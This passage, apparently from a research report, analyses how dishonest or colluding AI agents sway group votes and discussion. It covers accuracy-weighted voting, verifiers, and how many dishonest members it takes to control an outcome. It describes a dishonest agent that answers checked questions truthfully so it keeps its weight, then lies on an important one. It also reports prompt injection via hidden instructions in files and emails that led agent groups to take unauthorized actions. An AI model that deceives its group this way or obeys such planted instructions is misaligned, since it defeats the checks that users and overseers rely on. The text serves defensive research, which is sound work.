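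Weights based on checked accuracy are harder to fake. If past answers reveal the dishonest member and the group ignores it, the four honest members, breaking ties at random, are right 90% of the time, compared with 82% if the dishonest member keeps its vote. But a member that answers the checked questions honestly and lies only on an important question keeps its full weight. The experiments described here did not test this defence against a dishonest member.

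An outside verifier protects the group most when answers are easy to check, as with a program that must pass a complete set of tests. The group then needs only one right answer. If four honest members are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, at least one of them will be right 99.8% of the time. A client can rely on one honest server out of ten for the same reason.

Real agents' answers are less independent than this. Zhu and colleagues found that at least one of five initial answers was right 79% of the time for Qwen and 74% for Llama. A verifier that only selects among the answers cannot be right more often than that. When they chose varied answers from a pool of ten, the figures rose to 91% and 90%. This could make a verifier more useful, but they did not test one.

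The verifier must also be secure. The coordinating model in *MADBench* may have limited the damage from three colluders, but an attacker who controls that model can ignore every agent and return any answer. Discussion can also spread attacks unrelated to the vote. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in files and emails, groups took unauthorized actions 1.2 to 3 times as often as single agents, depending on the attacker's goal.

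### Do the effects follow coin-flipping limits?

The groups in these experiments are too small to show how the number of dishonest members needed to control the outcome grows with the size of the group. Coin-flipping theorems describe this growth, for example as √n in a majority vote among n members. Amayuelas and colleagues tested two to six agents, Berdoz and colleagues added malicious agents to a group of eight, and *MADBench* reports its collusion result for a group of five. √n rises only from 1.7 to 2.4 as a group grows from three to six members.

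The usual √n rule might not predict the effect correctly even for a simple vote, because it assumes that honest votes are fair coin tosses, but honest models are usually right more often than wrong. The table shows how much one dishonest voter can lower the probability of the outcome it opposes if votes are independent.

| Group size | Honest votes are fair coin tosses | Honest members are right 80% of the time |
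|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.8 points | 12.3 points |
| 11 | 12.3 points | 2.1 points |
| 21 | 8.8 points | 0.2 points |

Shared mistakes would slow the decline in the right-hand column, and discussion can undo that decline. In the averaging example with n members, one dishonest member lowers the others' belief by a fraction 1/(2n) each round. A larger group therefore delays the damage but does not prevent it if the discussion continues.

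To find out which pattern real models follow, researchers would need to vary the group size from about five to at least a hundred, and separately vary the number of dishonest members and the number of rounds. They should also record the vote before discussion, to separate the effect of the dishonest votes from that of persuasion. Questions with no right answer would allow a direct comparison with coin flipping.
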